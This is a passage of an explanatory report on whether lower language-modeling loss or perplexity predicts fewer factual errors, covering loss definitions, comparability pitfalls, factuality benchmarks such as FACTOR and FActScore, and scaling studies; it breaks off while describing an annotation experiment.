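# Whether lower language modeling loss predicts fewer factual errors

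## What loss, perplexity and factual error measure

Given the beginning of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. This training lowers a quantity called the loss. Developers often judge the finished model by its held-out loss, which is its loss on text that was not used in training, or by perplexity, which is the same measure on another scale.

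People who use a language model usually care about how often it states falsehoods, not about its loss. The two must be related, since a model that gives high probability to the sentences of an encyclopedia has presumably learned some of the facts in them. How closely they are related, and when lower loss does not mean fewer falsehoods, depends a good deal on what each figure measures.

For a text of N tokens, the loss is

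L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token n | all tokens before n)

where the sum runs over the tokens and the logarithm is natural, so the unit is nats per token. A token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing. A token at one half costs 0.69 nats, and one at a thousandth costs 6.91. Perplexity is exp(L). *The Languini Kitchen* (2023), a protocol for comparing language models, offers a handy reading of it as the vocabulary size of a model that guesses uniformly: a perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were picking evenly among ten tokens.

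Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and two models with invented probabilities.

| Token | Model A: p | Model A: −log p | Model B: p | Model B: −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| capital | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.004 | 5.52 |
| of | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| is | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Canberra | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
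| . | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| **Loss (average)** | | **2.36** | | **2.19** |
| **Perplexity** | | **10.6** | | **9.0** |

Model B has the lower loss. But suppose B gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 where the sentence has "Canberra". If each model continues the sentence with its most likely word, B names the wrong capital and A names the right one. B's loss is still lower because it better predicted that the sentence would be about Australia's capital. "Canberra", the only token that carries the fact, accounts for about 4 percent of A's total loss, while "capital" accounts for about 42 percent. The example shows that a model with lower loss can make a factual error that a model with higher loss avoids, though one made-up sentence proves nothing about averages over millions of tokens.

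### Entropy and excess loss

No model could bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero, because writers are free to go on in more than one way. If P is the true distribution of the text and Q the model's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(P) + KL(P, Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, the loss a perfect model would still have. KL(P, Q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, and this report calls it "excess loss".

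Nobody knows H(P) for English, but every model's expected loss is an upper bound on it. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss among many models as a rough estimate, about 0.71 bits per byte of text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, report 4.8 characters per token for one tokenizer on web text. At that ratio, the estimate would be roughly 2.4 nats per token, or a perplexity between 10 and 11. This conversion combines figures from two sets of texts, so it is not very reliable. Some unknown part of the 2.4 nats is still excess loss. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, consider accurate entropy estimates from ordinary next-token models computationally infeasible at present.

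Comparing two models does not require knowing H(P). The entropy is the same for both models on the same text, so it cancels, and the difference in their losses equals the difference in their excess losses. That difference does not show which parts of the text the better model predicts better. *Paloma* (2023), which introduces a benchmark of how well models fit many kinds of text, warns that frequent strings can dominate perplexity and hide subtler differences on other strings.

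Much of the entropy comes from the free choice of wording. Suppose that half of all writers put the fact as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the other half as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". A perfect model gives each opening a probability of one half and incurs a loss of 0.69 nats on the choice, although both sentences state the same fact. A model that gives Canberra and Sydney a probability of one half each incurs the same loss when the next word is "Canberra". The average loss does not distinguish between the two cases. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) makes the corresponding point about generated text, where uncertainty between equally good phrasings raises token-level entropy just as uncertainty about the answer does. There is some evidence that removing the effect of wording helps. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) assigned probabilities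 to meanings instead of word sequences, and the resulting entropy predicted a model's accuracy on trivia questions better than ordinary entropy did.

For multiple-choice questions, the split can be exact. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, divide the loss on a correct answer string into three terms: the loss from giving any of the listed options, from choosing the right one among them, and from spelling it out. Only the second term affects accuracy. For an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over about 39,000 tokens, they calculate a loss of about 135 bits for each correct answer on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. About 95 bits come from producing any listed option and 40 from picking the right one. A trained model would have very different numbers, but its loss divides in the same way.

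### When two perplexities are comparable

Two perplexities are comparable only if they were computed on the same text, with the same tokenizer and the same amount of preceding context.

Losses are comparable only on the same text, because texts differ in entropy. Scheibner and colleagues ran a single model on web pages, Wikipedia and poetry. The poetry was markedly harder to predict, but this isn't evidence that the model knows less about poems.

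The tokenizer matters because the loss is an average per token, and tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo illustrate this with a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over V tokens. Its loss is log V, which is 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000, so the smaller vocabulary gives a lower loss even though both models are equally useless. Unfamiliar text can also distort the comparison. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes a tokenizer that breaks a script missing from its training data into single bytes, which raises the token count and lowers the perplexity with no gain in knowledge.

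The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which does not depend on the tokenizer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how easily such supposedly minor details change results. The resulting measure, bits per byte, does not fully solve the problem. On English web text, it favors a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens among Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models. For models that other researchers had trained with 85 different tokenizers on the same documents in the same order, they also correlated bits per byte with scores on four benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and code. The correlations ranged from +0.02 to −0.30; a strong negative correlation would have meant that lower loss goes with better scores. None of the four benchmarks tests factual knowledge, and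 the scores were noisy, so these results are only a reason for caution when comparing loss across tokenizers.

Context lowers loss because earlier text helps to predict later text. Scheibner and colleagues found that loss on web text keeps falling up to about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that the perplexity of three long-context models also fell steadily as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically that the loss of a model limited to the last l tokens includes an extra term even if the model uses those tokens perfectly, because the text's entropy is higher given only those tokens than given all the earlier text.

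Passage length also distorts perplexity. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, scored 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles with GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI model. Most passages under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. Perplexity fell as passages grew longer and became somewhat more stable above 100 tokens. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 when joined. The length-weighted average of the separate scores is about 107, so the first sentence must have helped the model predict the second. In a short passage, the model has to predict most of the tokens with little preceding text.

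Perplexity can fall without the text becoming truer or more sensible. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times, the average perplexity dropped from 412 to under 5. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) put a string of nonsense in front of a short Chinese sentence, and the perplexity fell from 17.21 to 5.85. Their model fills in blanks using the words on both sides, so its perplexity is only an analogue of the one defined above. They suspect that dividing by length causes the drop, but division alone cannot fully explain it, because the sum in the numerator also grows with every token.

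The same effect influences model comparisons because evaluators often split a long document into non-overlapping windows and score each one separately, so the tokens at the start of each window have no context. A model with longer windows has fewer of these tokens, and Biderman and colleagues warn that the method systematically favors it.

### Measuring factual errors

Three families of tests recur in the research on factual error. They count different things.

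Closed-book question answering tests a model on factual questions without giving it documents to consult. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced the term in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They took T5, a Google model already trained on web text, and trained it further to answer from the question alone. They scored answers by exact match, which counts an answer as correct if it equals a listed one after both are lowercased and stripped of articles and punctuation.

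This procedure overstates the errors. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that it had marked wrong and found that only 62 percent were actually wrong. Twenty differed from the listed answer only in phrasing, twenty were correct but missing from the list, and seventeen were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article in question. Correcting for these cases raised the model's estimated accuracy from the mid-thirties to 57.8 percent. Roberts and colleagues also write that training for maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimizing loss, "provides no guarantees as to whether a model will learn a fact or not."

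Contrastive accuracy is closer to the loss. The tester takes a true sentence, changes a detail to make false versions, and counts the model as correct if it gives the true version the highest probability, usually averaged per token. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) introduced the FACTOR benchmark, which works this way and has three false versions of each true sentence. Comparing similar sentences removes most of the effect of wording. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" are identical up to the last word, so the probability of the shared words cancels. However, a model can rank Canberra above the three wrong cities in the test and still name a different wrong city when it generates its own answer.

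Neither method covers a page of free prose, in which a single sentence may hold one truth and two errors. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, deal with this by scoring small claims. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Ask the model for a biography of a named person, and set aside any response in which it declines.
2. Break the response into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. In the original study InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, drafted the list and human annotators revised it.
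3. Drop claims that are irrelevant to the request, and check each remaining one against Wikipedia.
4. Compute the share of supported claims in each response and average over responses.

The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to check each claim against them. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores, though they were less reliable on individual claims.

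The score assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that every claim is equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself, as *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, states. "Unsupported" is also a little weaker than "false". Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from one search-assisted system and found that nearly a quarter were labeled unsupported based on the whole page, often because Wikipedia did not mention something it should have if the claim were true.

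FActScore measures precision and does not account for how much a model writes, which matters when comparing models. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both scored about 40 percent, but Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46, so Alpaca made about 10 unsupported claims and Vicuna about 27. A model can also raise its FActScore by declining hard prompts. A closed-book test graded on accuracy alone instead counts every refusal as a wrong answer, so when a model can decline, its factual error rate is no longer one minus its accuracy.

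### Four comparisons

The question whether lower loss predicts fewer factual errors has no single answer until one says which models are under comparison.

In the simplest comparison, the models are different sizes of one family, trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. Min and colleagues found that factual precision rose with size across Alpaca models with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters. Loss normally falls as size increases, so it will look like a good predictor of factual precision, but so will anything else that improves with size. The result therefore cannot separate loss from the number of parameters as a predictor.

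Models from different families differ in more ways than models within one family. Among the 7-billion-parameter models in the same study, scores ranged from 17 percent for StableLM to about 40 percent for Alpaca and Vicuna, so size alone does not explain the scores. Training data and later tuning may account for the difference. Loss and errors may also correlate poorly across families because different tokenizers and context lengths make the losses hard to compare. Muhlgay and colleagues capped the context at 1,024 tokens for every model for this reason.

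Comparing checkpoints, or saved copies of a model, from one training run avoids that problem because the architecture, tokenizer and test text stay fixed and only the amount of training changes. But loss and training time change together, and the same drop in loss may reflect different kinds of learning early and late in training. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Scheibner and colleagues trained, predictions from short contexts quickly came close to their final quality, while predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly.

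The hardest test of loss as a predictor of factual accuracy compares models that were trained on different data or with different methods but reached the same held-out loss. Loss predicts that these models will be equally accurate, so any reliable difference between them is evidence against it as a predictor. Comparing models after the same number of training tokens is a weaker test, because the model with better recall may simply have the lower loss. A strong correlation between loss and accuracy across model sizes can help a developer choose between a small and a large model of one family, but not between two data mixtures whose losses agree to the second decimal.

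## Factual accuracy as models grow and loss falls

Before developers train a large language model, they usually train small ones and extrapolate from the results. Loss can be extrapolated because it falls along a smooth curve as parameters and training tokens increase. If accuracy varied just as predictably with loss, developers could use a few small training runs to forecast how often a large model will answer wrongly. Three studies from 2024 each found a close relation between loss and accuracy, but most of their tests measure something other than factual recall, so their results on facts need to be considered separately.

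### Average error as a function of loss

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three large text collections. They measured each model's held-out loss on web text and its error rate on 17 tests. The average error followed this equation:

Err(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL)

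L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the results for each training collection. Since perplexity is exp(L), the error also equals ε − k · perplexity^(−γ), a power law in perplexity.

Such a curve could arise in an idealized case. Suppose a correct answer consists of m tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of exp(−L), as if the answer were as hard to predict as average text. The whole answer then has a probability of exp(−mL), so a model that samples its answers errs with probability 1 − exp(−mL), which is the same equation with ε = k = 1 and γ = m. For a two-token answer, cutting the loss from 2 nats to 1 lowers the error from 98 to 86 percent, and cutting it to 0.5 nats lowers the error to 63 percent. Real answers can be much easier or harder to predict than average text, so it makes sense to leave the three constants free, as Gadre and colleagues do.

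The curve gets steeper as the loss falls, so a reduction of a tenth of a nat improves accuracy more for a model with low loss than for one with high loss. The lowest error the equation allows is ε − k · exp(−γE), because loss cannot fall below E, the entropy of the text. This error need not be zero, so if the curve held all the way down, a model with the lowest possible loss could still give wrong answers on these tests.

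To check the equation, Gadre and colleagues fitted it to six small models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and forecast the average error of a model with 6.9 billion. They started from the planned amount of training, so they had to predict both the loss and the error. The forecast was off by 0.05 percent of the actual error for one training dataset, 0.14 percent for another and 2.94 percent for the third. The 0.05 percent figure is probably partly luck, since leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised it to 10.64 percent.

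Forecasts for single tests were much worse. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, they were off by 5 to 29 percent, depending on the training dataset. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, they were off by 26 to 82 percent. Averaging over many tests evidently cancels much of the error, which still matters to anyone interested in one kind of task.

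Factual recall is one such kind, and it makes up a small share of the average. Of the 17 tests, BIG-bench QA WikiData tests factual recall directly, and ARC-Easy partly tests knowledge. Most of the others test reading comprehension, common sense, pronoun resolution or symbol manipulation. A model could lower its average error by getting better at reading comprehension, without learning any new facts. The equation is therefore good evidence that loss predicts general competence among models trained on the same data, but only indirect evidence about factual errors.

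### Loss or size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. A small model can reach the same loss as a large one if it trains for longer. If loss predicts ability better than size does, the two models should then get similar scores.

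Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same training data, tokenizer and architecture.

Two of their 12 tests measure closed-book question answering. One is TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions, and the other is a Chinese set they built from the NLPCC-KBQA collection. On both, accuracy rose in almost a straight line as loss fell. Across the checkpoints of the three large models, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.994 on TriviaQA and −0.982 on the Chinese questions, where −1 would be a perfectly straight line.

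These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because anything that changes steadily during training would also correlate strongly with accuracy. The better evidence is that models of different sizes have similar accuracy at the same loss. For example, two of the model sizes had indistinguishable TriviaQA scores at a loss of about 2.00. The 28 smaller models also largely fell on common curves, although they differed in size and amount of training. Larger models trained on the same data therefore seem to recall facts better mainly because their loss is lower.

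The definition of loss does not guarantee that models of different sizes with the same training loss will be equally accurate. Du and colleagues point out that the probability of a correct answer y to a question x is exp(−ℓ(y|x)), where ℓ(y|x) is the loss on that answer alone. The average training loss can differ from it. If nothing like the question occurred in training, ℓ(y|x) also depends on how well the model generalizes, which may vary with size even at equal training loss. The curves of accuracy against loss still coincide across model sizes, but this is an empirical finding about one data mixture.

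Du and colleagues also read losses and scores off the published charts for LLaMA, a family of Meta models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and most points again lay on one curve. The exception was the largest model early in training. While its loss was still above 1.8, it scored worse than smaller models at the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the published charts caused this, but they couldn't test it without access to the checkpoints.

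On some tests, accuracy does not improve until loss falls to a certain threshold. On MMLU, a four-option exam, all three large models stayed at about 25 percent, the level of guessing, until their loss fell to about 2.2. A Chinese exam and two versions of a mathematics test showed the same pattern with nearly the same threshold. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right option, which can rise without changing accuracy if another option is still ahead. This suggests that the threshold is not just an artifact of scoring by accuracy.

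Accuracy on the closed-book questions had no such threshold and rose from the start, as one would expect if models learn facts a few at a time. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this study's tokenizer and text, but the difference between the two kinds of test may well hold for other models.

### Models from different developers

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared models with different tokenizers and training data. They measured each model's loss in bits per character, which is similar to bits per byte, and gave every model the same maximum context of 1,900 tokens. To test knowledge, they used 131 million characters of web pages from September and October 2023, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them.

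One study covers 31 base models, which are models not yet trained further as assistants. Bits per character, a measure of loss, had a correlation of −0.93 with average score on 12 tests of knowledge, code and mathematics, so models with lower loss tended to score higher. The same straight line fitted models with quite different architectures. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, the correlation was −0.951.

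| Test | What it asks for | Correlation with loss, Du and colleagues | Correlation with bits per character, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | answers to trivia questions | −0.994 | −0.951 |
| Chinese questions from NLPCC-KBQA | answers to factual questions | −0.982 | not tested |
| MMLU | answers to exam questions | −0.903 | −0.890 |
| HellaSwag | the most plausible continuation | −0.994 | −0.881 |

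A straight line can be consistent with the exponential curve that Gadre and colleagues found, because well-trained models span a fairly narrow range of losses and any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short stretch.

Huang and colleagues' result for facts comes from only 19 of their 31 models. They tested the other 12, nine for code and three for mathematics, only in those fields. The 19 general-purpose models range from 6 to 72 billion parameters, and part of the correlation must come from this spread in size. For someone choosing between two 7-billion-parameter models, the correlation among models of that size would be more useful, but it is likely to be weaker because their losses are closer together.

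In the knowledge tests, scores were typically about two percentage points above or below the line. If these deviations are independent, two models with identical bits per character would typically differ by two or three points. Huang and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can shift scores by as much, so the scatter may be noise, but the correlation alone cannot rule out real differences in what the models know.

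Loss is apparently a better guide to knowledge when it is measured on text that resembles the test. When Huang and colleagues measured loss on code instead of web pages, it predicted the knowledge scores much less well. For MMLU, which draws heavily on exams and textbooks, the correlation strengthened from −0.890 to −0.930 when they measured loss on textbooks. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), a follow-up, examines the relation for code, not factual recall.

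Huang and colleagues also limit their claim to base models. Further training as an assistant changes the probabilities a model assigns to text, so its loss on ordinary web pages no longer measures the same thing as a base model's loss. Most people use assistants, for which the relation between loss and factual error is at best indirect.

### Closed-book accuracy and the frequency of facts

Models can make many factual errors even when the correlation between their loss and accuracy is close to −1. In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) tested six models from DeepMind's Gopher family, with between 44 million and 280 billion parameters. All six had trained on 300 billion tokens, so size was the main difference between them. Each model saw 15 sample questions with answers and then answered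 a new question from memory.

The largest model, more than 6,000 times the size of the smallest in its family, did best overall. But it matched a listed answer on only 21.7 percent of Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and 20.7 percent of HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining facts. Exact matching overstates the errors, as Roberts and colleagues found when they checked such answers by hand, but the model was still wrong more often than right.

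Lazaridou and colleagues raised the same model's accuracy on Natural Questions by four points, to 25.8 percent, by drawing 200 answers to each question and keeping the one to which the model gave the highest probability. The model's loss did not change, so the gain came only from how the answers were chosen.

Lower loss on the training text cannot correct some errors. The 280-billion-parameter model's training data ended in November 2020. On a set of questions whose answers depend on the date, the model answered 26.3 percent correctly overall but only 15.8 percent of 80 questions about 2021 and later. Giving the models passages from Google improved their answers to such questions and to others. On Natural Questions, a 1-billion-parameter model with search results outperformed the 280-billion-parameter model without them, although the smaller model's loss was presumably much higher.

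For events before the cutoff, an obvious explanation of the errors is that many facts are rare in the training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues linked recall to frequency in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). Testing this requires knowing what a model trained on, which developers often keep secret. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining text is public. It consists of about 97 million educational web documents. Gu and colleagues took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 10,570 from SQuAD, which asks about passages from Wikipedia, and for each question did the following:

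1. Search the training data by keyword and retrieve the 100 best-matching documents.
2. Keep the documents that contain the correct answer word for word.
3. Show another language model the text around the answer and ask whether it really answers the question. This removes coincidences, such as a mention of the singer Rihanna in an article about Icelandic musicians when the question is about a Justin Bieber song.
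4. Count the documents that remain.

About 66 percent of the Natural Questions and 71 percent of the SQuAD questions had at least one such document. A 1.9-billion-parameter model correctly answered 0.8 and 1.5 percent of the questions without one, respectively, so the search seems to have missed little that the model could use. The table below covers only the Natural Questions whose answers occur in the training data. Each range gives the lowest and highest exact-match scores among two or three versions of a model.

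| Parameters | Correct from memory | Correct with the passage in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.3–0.4% | 2.1–2.8% |
| 1.9 billion | 19.6–19.8% | 46.8–51.6% |
| 2.2 billion | 23.9–25.0% | 47.9–50.3% |

At the two larger sizes, models answering from memory were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on questions with one to five. Most questions are about rarer facts, with 20 or fewer supporting documents. When Gu and colleagues put a supporting passage in the prompt, frequency mattered less, but the models still did better on frequent facts.

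The smallest model showed no such effect. Gu and colleagues suggest that it lacks the capacity to memorize. But the last column of the table shows that this model also failed when its input contained the answer, so it may instead not have learned to answer questions. In that case, its closed-book score is weak evidence of which facts it stored.

The frequency counts are rough. A keyword search limited to 100 documents misses facts that are worded differently, and it cannot count beyond 100. Frequent facts also tend to concern well-known subjects, and people may ask easier questions about those. These flaws could make the effect look somewhat weaker or stronger than it is, but they are unlikely to explain a doubling of accuracy.

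Differences in how often facts appear in training data help to explain why loss predicts TriviaQA scores so well and why the prediction may not transfer to other tests. A fixed test contains a fixed mixture of common and rare facts. As a model's loss falls, the model learns more of these facts and its score rises smoothly. On a test of rarer facts, the same model's accuracy may be half as high, even though its loss is unchanged. A curve fitted to trivia questions therefore has to be refitted before it can be used to forecast errors about minor officials or obscure chemicals.

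### Questions that invite a misconception

All the results so far depend on the most likely continuation of a text usually being the true one. Lin, Hilton and Evans built *TruthfulQA* (2021) from questions for which this is doubtful, because many people believe a wrong answer. Larger models were less truthful than smaller ones on these questions.

This is what one should expect from a better imitation of human writing. Suppose that 70 percent of the texts on some subject repeat a misconception and 30 percent state the truth, and compare three invented models:

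| Model | Probability of the misconception | Probability of the truth | Expected loss at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 nats |
| Faithful to the texts | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 nats |
| Mostly truthful | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.11 nats |

The faithful model has the lowest possible loss, but it outputs the misconception more often than the undecided model does. If it always gives its most likely answer, it outputs the misconception every time. The truthful model is more accurate, but its loss is more than three times the faithful model's. For such a question, training to lower the loss makes the answer less accurate.

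Small models may do better on such questions partly because they have learned less. A model can repeat a popular error only if it has learned the error and connects it to the question. A small model that gives a vague or irrelevant answer avoids the misconception without having learned the truth.

This is consistent with the trivia results. Most texts that mention the capital of Australia probably name the right city, so imitating them tends to produce the right answer. *TruthfulQA* selects questions for which imitating human text tends to produce false answers, and its scores don't measure how common such questions are in ordinary use.

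The mechanism also depends on how a person asks. A model that has learned how reference works differ from casual conversation could repeat the misconception in a casual exchange and give the truth in a reference work, with low loss in both. After further training that rewards correct answers, the model no longer has to match the average writer, so a trend among models that mainly learned to predict text need not hold for assistants.

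### Flat scores on MMLU mathematics

A more recent study, *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025), appears to show that loss can fall without a gain in knowledge. It tested two older families of open models, OPT and Pythia, on mathematics questions from MMLU. As the OPT models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, loss on the task fell by 31 percent, from about 3.1 to 2.1, but accuracy stayed between 19 and 20 percent at every size. On an arithmetic task, accuracy rose from 2.4 to 31 percent while loss fell by 27 percent. Marín concludes that "knowledge retrieval tasks show negligible accuracy improvement" despite falling loss, and that models learn to give wrong answers with confidence.

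The questions come from high school mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra. Answering them takes some knowledge of definitions and theorems but mostly requires working out a solution, so a model could recall facts well and still fail. The flat scores therefore do not show that factual recall stops improving.

The sample was also small. The reported range of 19.2 to 20.4 percent corresponds to 48 to 51 correct answers out of 250, so the best and worst models differ by three questions. Each score has a sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a true improvement of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

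Guessing among four options would give about 62 correct answers, and would produce a score near 50 in roughly 4 percent of cases. Chance is a harder explanation to accept for all the models scoring so nearly the same. Marín takes this similarity as a sign of a systematic bias toward wrong answers. A simpler possibility is that the models mostly picked the same option letter regardless of the question. A model of any size that always answers "A" scores exactly the share of questions whose answer is A.

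The loss in this study is the negative log-probability of the correct answer to each question, not the loss on general text that developers use to judge a model. If the answer is a single letter, a model that gives A, B, C and D a probability of one quarter each has a loss of log 4, or 1.39 nats. The best loss in the study, 2.1, is worse than that, so the whole improvement from 3.1 to 2.1 could come from learning to reply with one of the four letters. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's division of the loss, the part that this learning reduces has no effect on accuracy.

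The same figures are evidence against the claim that models become more confident in wrong answers. A loss of 3.1 corresponds to a typical probability of 4.5 percent for the correct answer, and a loss of 2.1 to about 12 percent. If models became more certain of wrong options, they would give the correct one less probability, and their loss would rise.

The paper's MMLU scores are also inconsistent. In a separate experiment on two of the OPT models, the scores before any intervention are 50.0 and 43.8 percent, more than twice the 19 to 20 percent in the main result. These values would fit a sample of only 16 questions, but Marín does not explain the difference.

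Even if accuracy really did stay flat, that fits what Du and colleagues found. Their models also stayed at chance on MMLU until the loss fell below a threshold, and OPT and Pythia may never have reached theirs. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and notes that current models are considerably more complex.

Marín advises that growing these model families beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters helps little on knowledge-intensive tasks. Direct tests of factual recall suggest otherwise. In the study by Du and colleagues, closed-book accuracy kept rising as loss fell in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Marín's figures do illustrate that the loss on a multiple-choice test can fall by almost a third while a model gets no better at choosing the right option.

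## Models with similar perplexity and different factual accuracy

Perplexity can correlate strongly with factual accuracy across many models and still rank some pairs in the wrong order. Muhlgay and colleagues looked for such pairs among 17 models from three families, using their FACTOR benchmark.

### How FACTOR turns documents into questions

FACTOR takes a collection of reliable documents and makes one multiple-choice question from each:

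1. Choose a sentence of at least ten words. All the text before it in the document becomes the context.
2. Ask InstructGPT for several versions that contradict the sentence. It first lists the words it will change and then writes out the new sentence, which keeps the edits small. Different prompts ask for a wrong person or thing, a wrong action, a wrong time or place, a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, or a wrong link between events.
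3. Discard versions that do not contradict the original. A separate model, trained to recognize contradictions, must give "contradiction" a probability above 0.6. For pronoun errors the threshold is 0.3, because 0.6 removed 87.5 percent of them.
4. Discard versions that read badly. The average log-probability under GPT-2-small may be at most 0.2 nats per token below that of the original.
5. Keep three versions, with different kinds of error where possible.
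6. Give the tested model the context and compute the mean log-probability per token of all four sentences. The model is right if the true one has the highest.

One context is about a man named Donne, who became the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. In the true continuation, he becomes Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu after his term, in 1985. In one false version the year is 1987, and in another he declines the position.

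A model that guesses at random answers 25 percent of the questions correctly, but some questions are easier than they should be. Muhlgay and colleagues read 414 of the false sentences made from Wikipedia and found that 97.6 percent were false and 94 percent were fluent, but only 87.4 percent were self-consistent. A model can reject a self-contradictory sentence, such as one in which a couple divorces before marrying, without knowing anything about the couple. The fluency filter also lets through false sentences that are slightly less natural than the original, which makes the true sentence easier to pick.

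FACTOR tests every model on the same facts, including obscure ones, which is a clear advantage for comparing models. A test such as FActScore checks the claims each model generates, and these may cover only well-known facts.

### Where perplexity and FACTOR disagree

The Wikipedia part of FACTOR has 2,994 questions. Muhlgay and colleagues measured perplexity on 300 of the articles used for these questions, about 367,000 tokens. None of the models had been trained on these articles. Perplexity and accuracy correlated strongly overall, as they did for the models in the previous section, but some pairs of models had similar perplexity and different accuracy. The table shows two of these pairs. GPT-J-6B belongs to the GPT-Neo family, OPT is a family of models from Meta, and the number in each model's name is its parameter count in billions.

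| Model | Perplexity | Loss in nats | FACTOR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 7.4 | 2.00 | 53.5% |
| OPT-66B | 7.6 | 2.03 | 57.7% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 9.0 | 2.20 | 46.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 10.1 | 2.31 | 46.6% |

GPT-J-6B has a slightly lower loss than OPT-66B but answers about 126 fewer questions correctly. With nearly 3,000 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the 4.2-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Tokenization does not explain the gap either, since both models use GPT-2's tokenizer. The two smaller models are effectively tied, differing by only about nine questions, even though their losses differ by 0.12 nats.

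Among the same four models, accuracy rises at nearly the same rate in both families as loss falls. For each tenth of a nat, it rises by about 3.7 points from GPT-Neo-2.7B to GPT-J-6B and by about 3.9 points from OPT-2.7B to OPT-66B. At the same loss, however, an OPT model scores four to five points higher than a GPT-Neo model. Two models per family are too few to fit a reliable line, but if the pattern holds, a developer can use loss to compare two OPT models. Comparing an OPT model with a GPT-Neo model this way would be reliable only if their losses differed by well over a tenth of a nat.

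### Do the models' own texts agree with FACTOR?

To test whether models with higher FACTOR scores also make fewer false claims in their own writing, Muhlgay and colleagues had GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B write text that was likely to touch on the tested facts. They gave each model the context and the start of the true sentence, up to the point where a false version differs from it. In the example of the declined position, the model would continue from "After completing his term, he". Annotators then marked each continuation as true, false or neutral with respect to the fact, where neutral meant that the text did not address it.

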